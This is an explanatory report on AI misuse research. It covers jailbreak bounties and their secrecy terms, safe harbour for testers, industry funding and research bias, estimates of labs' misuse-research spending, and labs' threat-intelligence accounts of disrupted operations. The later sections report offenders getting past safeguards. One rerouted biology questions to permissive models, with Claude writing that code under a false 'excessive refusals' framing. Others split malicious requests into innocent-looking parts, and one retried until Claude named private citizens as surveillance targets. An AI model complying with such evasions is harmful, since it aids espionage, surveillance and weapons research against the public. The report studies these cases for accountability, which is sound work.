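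A dollar in credits is also worth less than a dollar in cash. The company sets the price of its own model and may spend much less than that to supply the computing. The recipient can't use credits to pay salaries or test a competitor's model. Credits are still useful to researchers who want to study Claude and would otherwise have to pay for it. Anthropic gives such researchers free credits through a separate access programme, and it has supported two new benchmarks that measure how well models write exploits.

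Glasswing's early results suggest that the people receiving credits were short of something other than credits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious, and reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. Of those, about 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious.

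The volunteers who maintain open-source software had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The number was low partly because many of the reports were recent, and maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also acknowledged that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check, report and fix flaws. Credits can help if a model drafts the repairs, which is one purpose of the newer fund, but maintainers who already have more reports than they can read might benefit more from a salary.

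### What outside researchers have to agree to

Participants in Anthropic's bounty must sign a confidentiality agreement. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they took part. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not disclose the test questions, details of the classifiers, or any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may keep, share and publish whatever they submit indefinitely. OpenAI requires similar secrecy about every prompt, reply, finding and message in its biology bounty.

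Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons would give it to attackers. But the terms are stricter than usual for software security, where researchers generally publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix is available. Anthropic follows this convention for flaws it finds in other people's software, but its bounty program sets no date when testers may publish flaws in Claude's safeguards.

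One justification for the difference is that a jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, which might remain vulnerable after Anthropic has fixed its own. That would be a reason to warn those companies, but the tester needs Anthropic's permission to warn them too.

The public therefore depends on the company to report what its testers found. Anthropic has published a good deal, including the methods that beat its 2025 challenge, but it chooses what to publish and when. It offers more privacy for external evaluations than for the bounty, with zero data retention where possible.

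People who test safeguards without permission break the usage policies and can lose their accounts, because a classifier can't distinguish a researcher's jailbreak from a criminal's. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that these policies were meant to deter malicious users but also prohibited safety research, and that companies enforced them by suspending accounts. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, also threatened legal action against people who tested it for copyright infringement. None of the seven leading developers in the study offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers, according to a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

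*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that the implied threat of a ban discourages people from demonstrating flaws at all. This effect is hard to measure because studies that were never started leave no record. The threat would be greatest for people who use the same account for this research and their ordinary work.

The usual remedy is a safe harbour, in which a company promises not to punish people who test its systems in good faith and follow certain rules. Software security has had such protections for years, but they didn't clearly cover someone who gets a chatbot to produce harmful text. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard version for AI. CyberScoop reported that this version builds on a change in US Justice Department policy that gave security researchers more legal freedom.

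Such a framework helps researchers only if the company whose model they want to test has adopted it. A promise not to sue also has limited value if the company can still close the researcher's account.

The bounties give permission only to people the companies accept, and only for certain subjects. For example, a biologist can apply to attack the classifiers that protect against biological weapons, but a criminologist who wants to measure how readily a chatbot helps with romance scams would struggle to fit that work into any of these programmes.

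### Does company money discourage unwelcome questions?

Critics worry that researchers who depend on AI companies for money will avoid questions that could embarrass them. The clearest evidence comes from other industries. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language AI, cites an analysis of nutrition papers which found that those funded entirely by industry were seven times more likely than those with no industry money to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. Research on medicines also tends to favour the companies that pay for it.

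These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of the money, because companies can choose to fund studies of products they already expect to do well. They also apply poorly to some misuse research, such as jailbreak bounties, because a drug company hopes its trial will succeed, while a lab offering a bounty pays testers for getting past its safeguards.

The evidence from AI research itself is mostly about influence and disclosure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by big tech companies had more citation impact but were also more insular. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares the industry's influence on research with that of the tobacco companies. It also criticises a well-known article on AI policy because five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies.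 The article should have disclosed those ties, but the omission doesn't show that its conclusions were wrong.

Disclosure rules may also miss the ties to companies that matter most in misuse research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that most scientists know they should report payments and shares but differ in whether they declare past funding, collaboration or special access to data. A researcher who has never taken a company's money may still hesitate to criticise it if her next study needs its logs.

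The companies' influence on the misuse programmes is easiest to see in the choice of questions. The labs' jailbreak bounties concentrate on biology. The Gray Swan contest was about prompt injection, which threatens the labs' paying customers. The AI Safety Fund invited proposals on synthetic content, the topic closest to fake intimate images, but none of the 11 project titles mentions synthetic content. No bounty rewards evidence that a safeguard blocks too much legitimate work. One of the few outside measurements of Fable 5's false positives came from a personal website.

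There may be innocent reasons for these choices. Biological weapons could kill far more people than scams, and the fund may have received few good proposals on synthetic content. Companies also know which weaknesses worry them most. But if they all choose their questions this way, common harms such as fraud will get less attention from outsiders than their frequency justifies.

Company funding doesn't always prevent criticism. FAR.AI, which had exposed weaknesses in layered defences, is among the AI Safety Fund's latest grantees. Anthropic disclosed that its biology filters had been off for contractors and raised its own risk rating as a result. These examples show that unwelcome findings can become public, but not how many others stayed inside the companies.

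The main argument for working with the companies is that outsiders cannot study much misuse without company data and models. This is true of some questions. Only a provider can search its own logs for a scam network, and researchers need access to Claude without its safeguards to run a trial of how much that version helps a novice.

Outsiders can study other questions without help. Mariaccia and colleagues compared commercial safeguards that anyone can buy or download, and Pramod and colleagues tested monitors built on an open-weight model. But these results may not apply to the labs' internal systems. The AI Safety Fund's first round, announced in 2024 in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, was similarly limited to research on deployed versions of models. That excludes the period before release, when a finding could most easily change a lab's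 plans.

Researchers who need access to a lab's models can still be funded and chosen by someone else. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, is publicly funded and tests models by agreement with the labs. OpenAI gave it and its American counterpart access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test the model's abilities and safeguards. The institute also publishes general findings about the labs' safeguards, which participants in the labs' biology bounties could not do without permission. Its success in finding jailbreaks may be due as much to its testers' skill and access as to their independence.

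The AI Safety Fund has become less separate from its donors. An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed it until Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum then took over, so an association of AI companies now manages the money for research into those companies' products. The Forum describes the latest selection as a rigorous review of competing proposals, and the inclusion of FAR.AI suggests that it doesn't screen out critics.

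Independent funders offer similar sums. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, awards between $4.5 million and $5.5 million a year through its *Secure AI Grant*, about as much as the AI Safety Fund's latest 11 grantees received together. Its grants typically range from $10,000 to more than $300,000. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports grants of up to £200,000 each from the British government. But those projects examine the effects of building AI into systems such as healthcare and energy grids, so little of the money may go to research into misuse.

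Independent grants can pay for staff, computing and studies of models that anyone can use. A university team with such a grant would still need a company's permission to examine the company's misuse records or test its model without safeguards.

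## How much do labs spend on misuse research?

The widely reported figures for labs' spending are company-wide totals, so nobody can work out from them exactly how much goes to misuse research, but they do narrow the range of plausible answers. Anthropic's figures are the most useful because the company had to disclose its accounts to investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

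### What the companies' accounts show

Anthropic had $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Computing and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion, about three times as much as in 2024. The remaining roughly $5.3 billion paid for staff and everything else.

The computing total combines research with the cost of answering customers' requests. Epoch AI, a research group, separates the two. It estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research in 2025, mostly by counting what the company reportedly spent on training models, and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Epoch calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative, since they come from press reports that predate the prospectus. Its figure for Anthropic's total expenses is almost $3 billion too low, but its two computing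 estimates add up to $6.8 billion, fairly close to the prospectus's computing total, so most of the error is in other expenses. The $4.1 billion is therefore a reasonable rough figure for research computing, though it excludes researchers' pay.

Spending has grown very quickly since then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, which implies operating expenses of about $17 billion. Sacra, which publishes research on technology companies, gives revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter. That implies expenses of about $17.5 billion, more than in the previous six months, including about $2 billion to match donations to charity. Some of that $2 billion may reach organisations that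 study AI risks, but it isn't a research budget.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Epoch calculates from these that research computing made up 45% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year. Epoch divides costs into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else, so the pay of an engineer who studies jailbreaks falls into the same category as that of one who makes the model better at programming.

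OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale in June 2026, so the public can't yet read the filing. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have published accounts for years, but their research totals are of little help here because they also cover products such as phones, headsets and advertising systems. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* says that Google spends up to 15% of its revenue on research and development, but that figure doesn't show how much goes to AI, let alone to research into its misuse.

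### What counts as misuse research?

A lab's spending on misuse research would be hard to calculate as a single figure, even with full access to its books, because much of the work serves several purposes. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, its main aim was to stop blocking harmless questions. The company could count that work as misuse research, because the classifier exists to prevent misuse, or as product development.

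The overlap with alignment research is just as large. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to find out whether Claude had broken into other real systems. It was investigating the model's behaviour, but the same kind of search can find criminals. Prompt injection belongs to both misuse research and ordinary computer security. A lab might also class the wages of people who review suspicious accounts as moderation or customer support. A narrow definition might include only studies of how people misuse models and experiments with new safeguards. A broad one could add refusal training, account reviews and the cost of running the classifiers, and might easily produce a figure several times as high.

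Computing costs add another difficulty. Suppose the 481 million transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens each, and that Anthropic spent $1 per million tokens to have a model read them. The search would have cost about $4.8 million, nearly as much as the AI Safety Fund gave to its latest 11 projects combined. Both assumptions are invented, but they show how an investigation by a few people can cost more in computing than in salaries.

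The company also has to decide what an hour of its own computing is worth. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. If computing is scarce, a dollar's worth used for misuse research could have brought in about two dollars from customers. A manager deciding whether to approve the project might therefore value its computing at about twice the cost an accountant would record.

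### What publications reveal

Labs' accounts don't show how much they spend on misuse research, so researchers have counted what labs publish instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, all collected in January 2026. Finke used a Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, and then estimated how each company's share of safety work had changed over time.

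The share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind, and clearly fallen at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety-minded company came mostly from its work around 2023. He warned that the companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did, and that a blog post from one company may represent far more work than a paper from another.

Readers pointed out more serious problems in comments on a second copy of the article. Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which the count did not include, so the fall may partly reflect where the company publishes. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research that has nothing to do with chatbots, which lowers its safety share. Another reader argued that no one can answer the question from public data, because labs keep secret most of their work on improving their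 best models.

That secrecy makes safety look like a larger share of a lab's research than it is, while secrecy about misuse makes it look smaller. A lab has good reasons not to publish a working jailbreak, the signals it uses to recognise a returning criminal, or a test showing which steps of a weapons project its model can help with. Nobody outside the labs knows which effect is larger. Finke's categories also don't separate misuse from other safety topics, so his results would look the same if a lab moved half its safety researchers from misuse to alignment.

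In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they credited each institution with a fraction of a paper according to its share of the authors. By that measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

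The companies' safety work was mostly about aligning and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes risks after release, such as misinformation, medical use and false answers. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched. The category closest to misuse, which covered spam, phishing, misinformation and disinformation, included eight of the companies' 1,527 papers (about 0.5%) and 53 of the universities' 3,578 (about 1.5%). In the whole database, Strauss and colleagues found just four papers on moderation and filtering.

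However, the 4% isn't an estimate of misuse research. More than a third of the matching company papers were about accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors. The search terms didn't include malware, jailbreaks or biological weapons, so a company could have doubled its research on biological misuse without changing the result. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the documents that accompany new models and contain many of the labs' published misuse tests. Their data end before Anthropic and Google published their work on probes and before Anthropic introduced self-assessment.

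Paper counts are an especially poor guide to spending. Carnegie Mellon University published 878 papers on generative AI and Anthropic published 62, counted by the same fractional method, but the university surely didn't spend 14 times as much. Counting staff would include unpublished work, but it would require records of how people divide their time and would leave out the cost of computing.

### What different shares would imply

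Without a disclosed figure, we can only calculate how much money a given share of the budget would be. The table uses shares of 0.5%, 2% and 5%, which are illustrative and not based on evidence about what Anthropic spends. It applies them to Epoch's estimate of spending on research computing in 2025, to all operating expenses in 2025, and to the roughly $34.5 billion of operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026.

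| Share spent on misuse research | Research computing, 2025 ($4.1 billion) | All operating expenses, 2025 ($12.65 billion) | All operating expenses, January to September 2026 ($34.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $21 million | $63 million | $173 million |
| 2% | $82 million | $253 million | $690 million |
| 5% | $205 million | $633 million | $1.7 billion |

The true research budget for 2025 lies between the figures in the first two columns, since it includes researchers' pay but not the cost of serving customers. The choice of base affects the result about as much as the choice of percentage. If a company said it spent 2% on misuse research, the amount for 2025 could be $82 million or $253 million, depending on the base.

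Staff costs give a rough check on the figure. If a lab had 100 people working full time on misuse, and each cost $1 million a year in pay, shares and computing, the total would be $100 million, or about 0.8% of Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses. The share would be 0.2% with 30 people and 4% with 500. The team sizes and the cost per person are invented too, but they suggest that spending 5% of all expenses on misuse research would require a very large team or very heavy use of computing.

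Almost any of these sums would exceed what labs are publicly known to pay outsiders. The smallest, $21 million for one company in one year, is about twice what the AI Safety Fund has raised from all its donors since 2023. Government grants are about the same size as private ones. The UK AI Security Institute's grant round was worth £4 million (roughly $5 million), not counting what the institute spends on its own model testing.

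These comparisons suggest that most misuse research takes place inside the labs, unless their spending on it is far below 0.5%. In that case, the prizes and grants are a poor guide to total spending, and a lab could double them without noticeably changing its budget. The extra money would make much more difference to the outside researchers who receive it.

### Is the spending too low?

Economists would expect a lab to spend too little on preventing misuse if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a scam network uses a lab's model to steal $50 million, and the lab loses $2 million in legal costs and reputational damage. Preventing the scam would be worth up to $50 million to society but only $2 million to the lab. A lab that considered only its own interests would reject a $10 million project that was certain to stop the scam.

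Some pressures narrow that gap. Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for more than two weeks under the export controls of June 2026, which followed a jailbreak. Banks and other large customers want to know when criminals steal their accounts. But these pressures apply mainly to hacking, weapons and losses that fall on customers. The victim of a romance scam usually has no contract with the lab and no way to find out which model wrote the messages. Labs therefore seem more likely to underspend on fraud and harassment than on biological weapons.

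Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives have already distorted research. They note that Anthropic had documented people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks, but argue that these findings hadn't led to proportionate investment in post-release safeguards. They also criticise Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations, for covering the company's app but not business customers who use Claude through the API.

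This criticism is weaker now than in 2025. Anthropic has since published several studies of monitoring, and its self-assessment system exposed a large case of child abuse violations by one of those business customers. The original argument also relied heavily on publications, which can't show what a company was doing privately.

Not everyone who wants labs to spend more on safety wants the money to go to misuse research. Strauss and colleagues complain that companies' risk disclosures are almost exclusively about malicious users, and that companies neglect harm from ordinary commercial products, such as chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. Finke thinks the share of research devoted to safety as a whole should be very high, but deliberately doesn't discuss the reasons. One reader of his article argued that the labs' safety teams do nothing to prevent human extinction, so their size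 hardly matters. That objection is about AI systems that escape human control, so it has little force against misuse safeguards such as classifiers that stop fraud.

Anthropic could afford to spend more on misuse research. Tully reports that it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments and generated about $3.45 billion in free cash flow in the first half of 2026. An extra $100 million would be less than 0.1% of that reserve. Much of the money is already committed, because Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and can't cancel about 70% of them. But $100 million is tiny compared with those contracts too, so they don't explain a decision not to spend it.

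A better argument against a bigger budget is that money often isn't the constraint. Skilled testers of AI agents are scarce, and open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. A larger research budget wouldn't necessarily have helped anyone find the setting that turned off Anthropic's biology filters for contractors, although some of the money could have paid for an outside audit.

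A small amount of research can also save a lot of money. Anthropic's first classifiers increased the cost of running a model by 23.7%, while the company estimates that the latest design adds about 1%. If each had applied to all of the $2.7 billion that Epoch estimates for serving customers in 2025, the first would have cost $640 million a year and the second $27 million. Anthropic never ran either on all its traffic, so the difference isn't what it actually saved. Still, a lab has a commercial reason to fund research that makes safeguards cheaper, and much less reason to fund research that adds to its costs by finding new kinds of harm.

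Research budgets also leave out sales that a company loses because of its safeguards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the data retention rules for Fable among Anthropic's difficulties in the third quarter, when its growth slowed. Anthropic introduced those rules partly to detect misuse. A lab that loses customers this way may give up more in sales than it spends on research, and the loss won't appear in its accounts as a cost.

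### What would labs have to disclose?

Outsiders would learn more from separate figures for studying misuse, developing safeguards, running them and reviewing user accounts than from a single total for "safety", which a company could raise by relabelling work it already does. Each figure would need to separate staff costs from computing costs, and the company would have to keep the same definitions from year to year. An auditor could check whether a sample of projects belonged in their categories. Publishing these totals would give attackers almost no help, so the usual reason for keeping safeguards secret doesn't apply. A more plausible objection is that competitors might learn something about a lab's priorities.

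An outside check matters because a company has reasons to describe its spending differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to make the company sound as normal as possible to investors. A lab seeking a government's trust would be tempted to overstate both.

Spending figures alone wouldn't show whether a lab was spending too little. Outsiders would also need to know what another $10 million would buy, for example how many more hours an expert would need to find a jailbreak, or how many more scam networks investigators would close. A lab could publish such results alongside its spending, and list the projects it turned down for lack of money or staff.

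Strauss and colleagues would go further and give outsiders access to records of how people use the systems. For high-risk uses, companies would provide three privacy-protected streams of data: logs of events, traces of what the system did, and descriptions of the model involved. Approved academics would see limited samples, and accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements. Regulators could demand the rest. The researchers compare this to American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from lawsuits over reports made in good faith.

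Such access would help show how much misuse the safeguards fail to stop, which matters more than how much labs spend. It would also be much harder to arrange, because companies fear that the records would be used against them in court, and Anthropic couldn't pass on records that large customers now keep in their own storage.

Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to publish either kind of information. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its investors' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. That duty doesn't require it to spend a set amount on misuse research. A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so a resolution demanding a spending figure would fail without the founders' support. The Long-Term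 Benefit Trust can generally choose a majority of the board, and the board could order the disclosure itself.

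## What do reports of disrupted misuse show?

Few outsiders can read a lab's records, so most public knowledge of real misuse comes from the labs' own reports. These reports are based on threat intelligence, in which investigators find out who is misusing a service, how, and why. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish such reports, which mostly describe individual cases.

### From a first signal to a ban

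Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides an investigation into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A case can start with the company's detection tools, its enforcement staff, a partner's tip or public information. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through tips. OpenAI passed on a warning about repeat offenders in Kenya, and researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner pointed to an operation in the Central African Republic.

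Investigators then review the activity to learn what the user wanted and look for anything else that belongs to the same operation. In one case, about 70 news sites that seemed unrelated all ran on the same hosting set-up, which let Anthropic trace them to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency.

Attribution means working out who is responsible. Users often reveal this themselves. Several Iranian propagandists hid their location with virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers, but told Claude where they worked. Anthropic states how confident it is in many of its conclusions. It has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind one influence operation, but low confidence that a China-based user who sought informants in Syria was a contractor rather than a state security body.

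The ban covers every account that investigators can link to the operation. One man who mass-produced fake news for rural Bangladesh had rotated through 29 accounts. Anthropic then uses what it learned to improve its safeguards and shares it with those who can act on it, such as governments, other labs, social media platforms and victims. It also publishes technical traces, including web addresses the offenders used, so other companies can search their own systems for them.

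### What Anthropic counted, and how it judged uplift

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table counts the report's main case studies. Each lab accused of distillation counts as one case.

| Kind of harm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 5 | Russian espionage against Ukrainian officials and drone makers |
| Influence operations | 9 | A fake grassroots campaign in Kenya |
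| Surveillance | 10 | A phone-interception platform for Mali's intelligence service |
| Scams and fraud | 1 | More than 20 dating apps filled with AI personas |
| Biological misuse | 5 | Work to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | Guidance software for a rocket in Yemen |
| Distillation | 7 | More than 151 million exchanges harvested by Alibaba |

These numbers don't show how common each kind of misuse is. Fraud is among the best-documented criminal uses of AI, yet there is one fraud case and ten surveillance cases. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity and that the cases aren't typical.

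For cyber operations, Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. As an example of speed, one criminal went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. As an example of scale, a lone activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations. Anthropic doesn't define depth, but seems to mean how much specialist knowledge an attacker can use.

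These are investigators' judgements, with no comparison group like the one in Anthropic's trial of weapons planning. Nobody knows how far the activist would have got with another model, or with none. Anthropic also found that none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique and that people still chose the targets. In its view, AI mainly reduced the labour an attack requires.

Influence operations have a more concrete measure, the Breakout Scale, which outside researchers also use. It runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations it reported, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. The Category Four operation was Russian and broadcast daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of the content in the nine cases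 drew little or no response from real people.

### Three operations and how far they got

A group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, targeted roughly 50 organisations, including government agencies in several regions. Anthropic describes the operation as espionage. Two members of the group were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group used Claude to survey foreign government networks, search for unknown flaws in security products, and collect public military and policy documents. Some of this work continued while the operators were away.

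The group had fifty targets, but Anthropic describes far fewer break-ins. The group copied students' personal data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems, and took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic detected the group after these thefts, then banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. It doesn't explain what first alerted its investigators, so readers can't tell which safeguard worked.

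The chikungunya case began much earlier in the chain. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which causes fever and severe pain. Such work can help with vaccines, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the research at a military institute.

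The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic investigated anyway. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed governments and other labs. The operator was back within days, and then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change after the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups.

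The classifier therefore worked on the original request, but the ban barely slowed the operator. Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. It can more firmly establish that people knowingly evaded its regional restrictions, which is itself misuse.

In Mali, one subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It could produce a dossier on any phone number without the court order that Malian law requires for some records. Anthropic banned the subscriber, which ended the use of Claude in the design work. But the intelligence service had already installed the platform on its own machines with a local AI model, so the ban did not affect it.

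### Why did almost no case involve Fable or Mythos?

Anthropic states that all the misuse involved its smaller or older model families, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, except for one case of illicit distillation, which involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. One possible reason is that Fable and Mythos-class models have stronger safeguards, and the apparent exception supports this. Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after the safeguards interfered. Its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

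That is unusually direct evidence that safeguards influenced an offender's choice, but distillation is a special case. Distillation takes a very large number of answers, so a classifier that blocks many of them can ruin the project, while a thief may need only a few answers.

Timing also explains much of this. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and export controls then made it unavailable for more than two weeks, so it was available for about 65 days of a nine-month period, or roughly a quarter. Several of the operations took place in the spring or earlier and could not have used it. Mythos models were open only to vetted organisations, so they had few users and even fewer anonymous ones. Investigations take time, so misuse from August might not have been included in a report published on 10 September.

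Anthropic may also have missed some cases, though this is less likely for Fable than for models whose customers had zero data retention, because a 30-day retention rule then applied to Fable. Fable also passes many risky requests to Opus, a weaker model, so an attacker who started with Fable might have received the useful answer from Opus. Anthropic doesn't explain how it would classify such a case.

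Anthropic could distinguish between some of these explanations by publishing the rate of confirmed misuse per million conversations on Fable and Opus over the same weeks. A lower rate on Fable would mean that its short availability isn't the whole explanation, though differences between the two models' customers could still account for part of the gap.

### What OpenAI and Google have reported

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence operations, "Dark Clark" from Russia and "Bogus Bylines" from Iran (*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre's local employees did much of its published research themselves and apparently didn't know who they worked for, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian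 and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. OpenAI still rated the operation Category Five on its impact scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. An operation can therefore be important even when AI contributes little to it, and closing its ChatGPT accounts may inconvenience the operators more than it limits what they can do.

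*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes how the operatives used the chatbot for their internal reports. These reports gave OpenAI a rare view of the operation, but staff have reason to exaggerate when reporting to a boss. Their claims about false stories reaching the news need checking against what news outlets published.

The Iranian operation is easier for outsiders to measure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that it used seven fake journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, but that count doesn't show how many people read the articles or were persuaded by them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says that another Russian campaign, which promoted a self-described expert community in Israel, had reached relatively small audiences.

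Because Google owns Mandiant, a company that helps organisations respond to break-ins, it can see what attackers did to their victims as well as the preparation that a lab's logs may show. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* combines evidence from Mandiant's investigations, from Gemini and from Google's own research.

The May edition includes the first case Google has identified of an attacker using an exploit that it believes was developed with AI for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. That caution is appropriate because nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened. According to Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, a newer edition, *From Prompting to Autonomy*,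 also covers both Gemini and other companies' tools.

The companies all describe AI acting more autonomously in the misuse they disrupt. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used AI to carry out highly autonomous attacks. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Anyone can now download software that organises AI agents in much the same way, so banning the original group could not stop the method from spreading. But investigators who look for novel cases will find the most autonomous attacks first, so their cases show that these attacks have spread to new kinds of offender but not how common they are among all attacks.

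### Can outsiders check the claims?

When the September report came out, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic's claims could not be verified. This is partly true. Outsiders can't read the conversations, and in the biology cases Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries and left out some of the biological details. It wanted to avoid exposing working scientists to harm and had good reason not to spread dangerous information. Readers therefore have to take its description of the research, and its judgement of how worrying the work was, largely on trust.

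Other cases are much easier to check. The fake news sites had public addresses, and Anthropic matched some of Claude's text to posts on Russian state media's channels. The researchers who track Wagner confirmed the identities of people in the Central African operation independently. Two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft had described one of the Russian hackers' methods. An Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company's product closely resembled one that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had uncovered in 2023.

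This outside evidence supports the claim that the operations existed more strongly than it supports Anthropic's account of how well it handled them. A journalist can confirm that a fake website existed, but not how many requests Claude refused or how soon Anthropic noticed the account.

Companies also admit failures in their reports. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. An Iranian user had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused but had more success after splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces. These admissions make the reports more credible, though companies still decide which failures to include.

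### Cases nobody found

A careless user who names an employer, reuses old prompts or sends thousands of messages is easier to catch than a careful one who asks a few questions through a stolen account. The cases that labs could report therefore probably overrepresent large and careless operations. Anthropic then selects the most striking cases, which may counteract this bias by favouring unusually skilled offenders. Outsiders cannot correct for either effect without knowing how many cases the company examined and left out.

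Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and shared some results with Verizon for its annual study of data breaches. These accounts are a better basis for describing banned hackers than five selected case studies, but they still cover only people whom Anthropic caught.

Anthropic systematically searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have served harmful ends. Without that search, five alarming biology cases might suggest that most researchers linked to these institutions were doing dangerous work.

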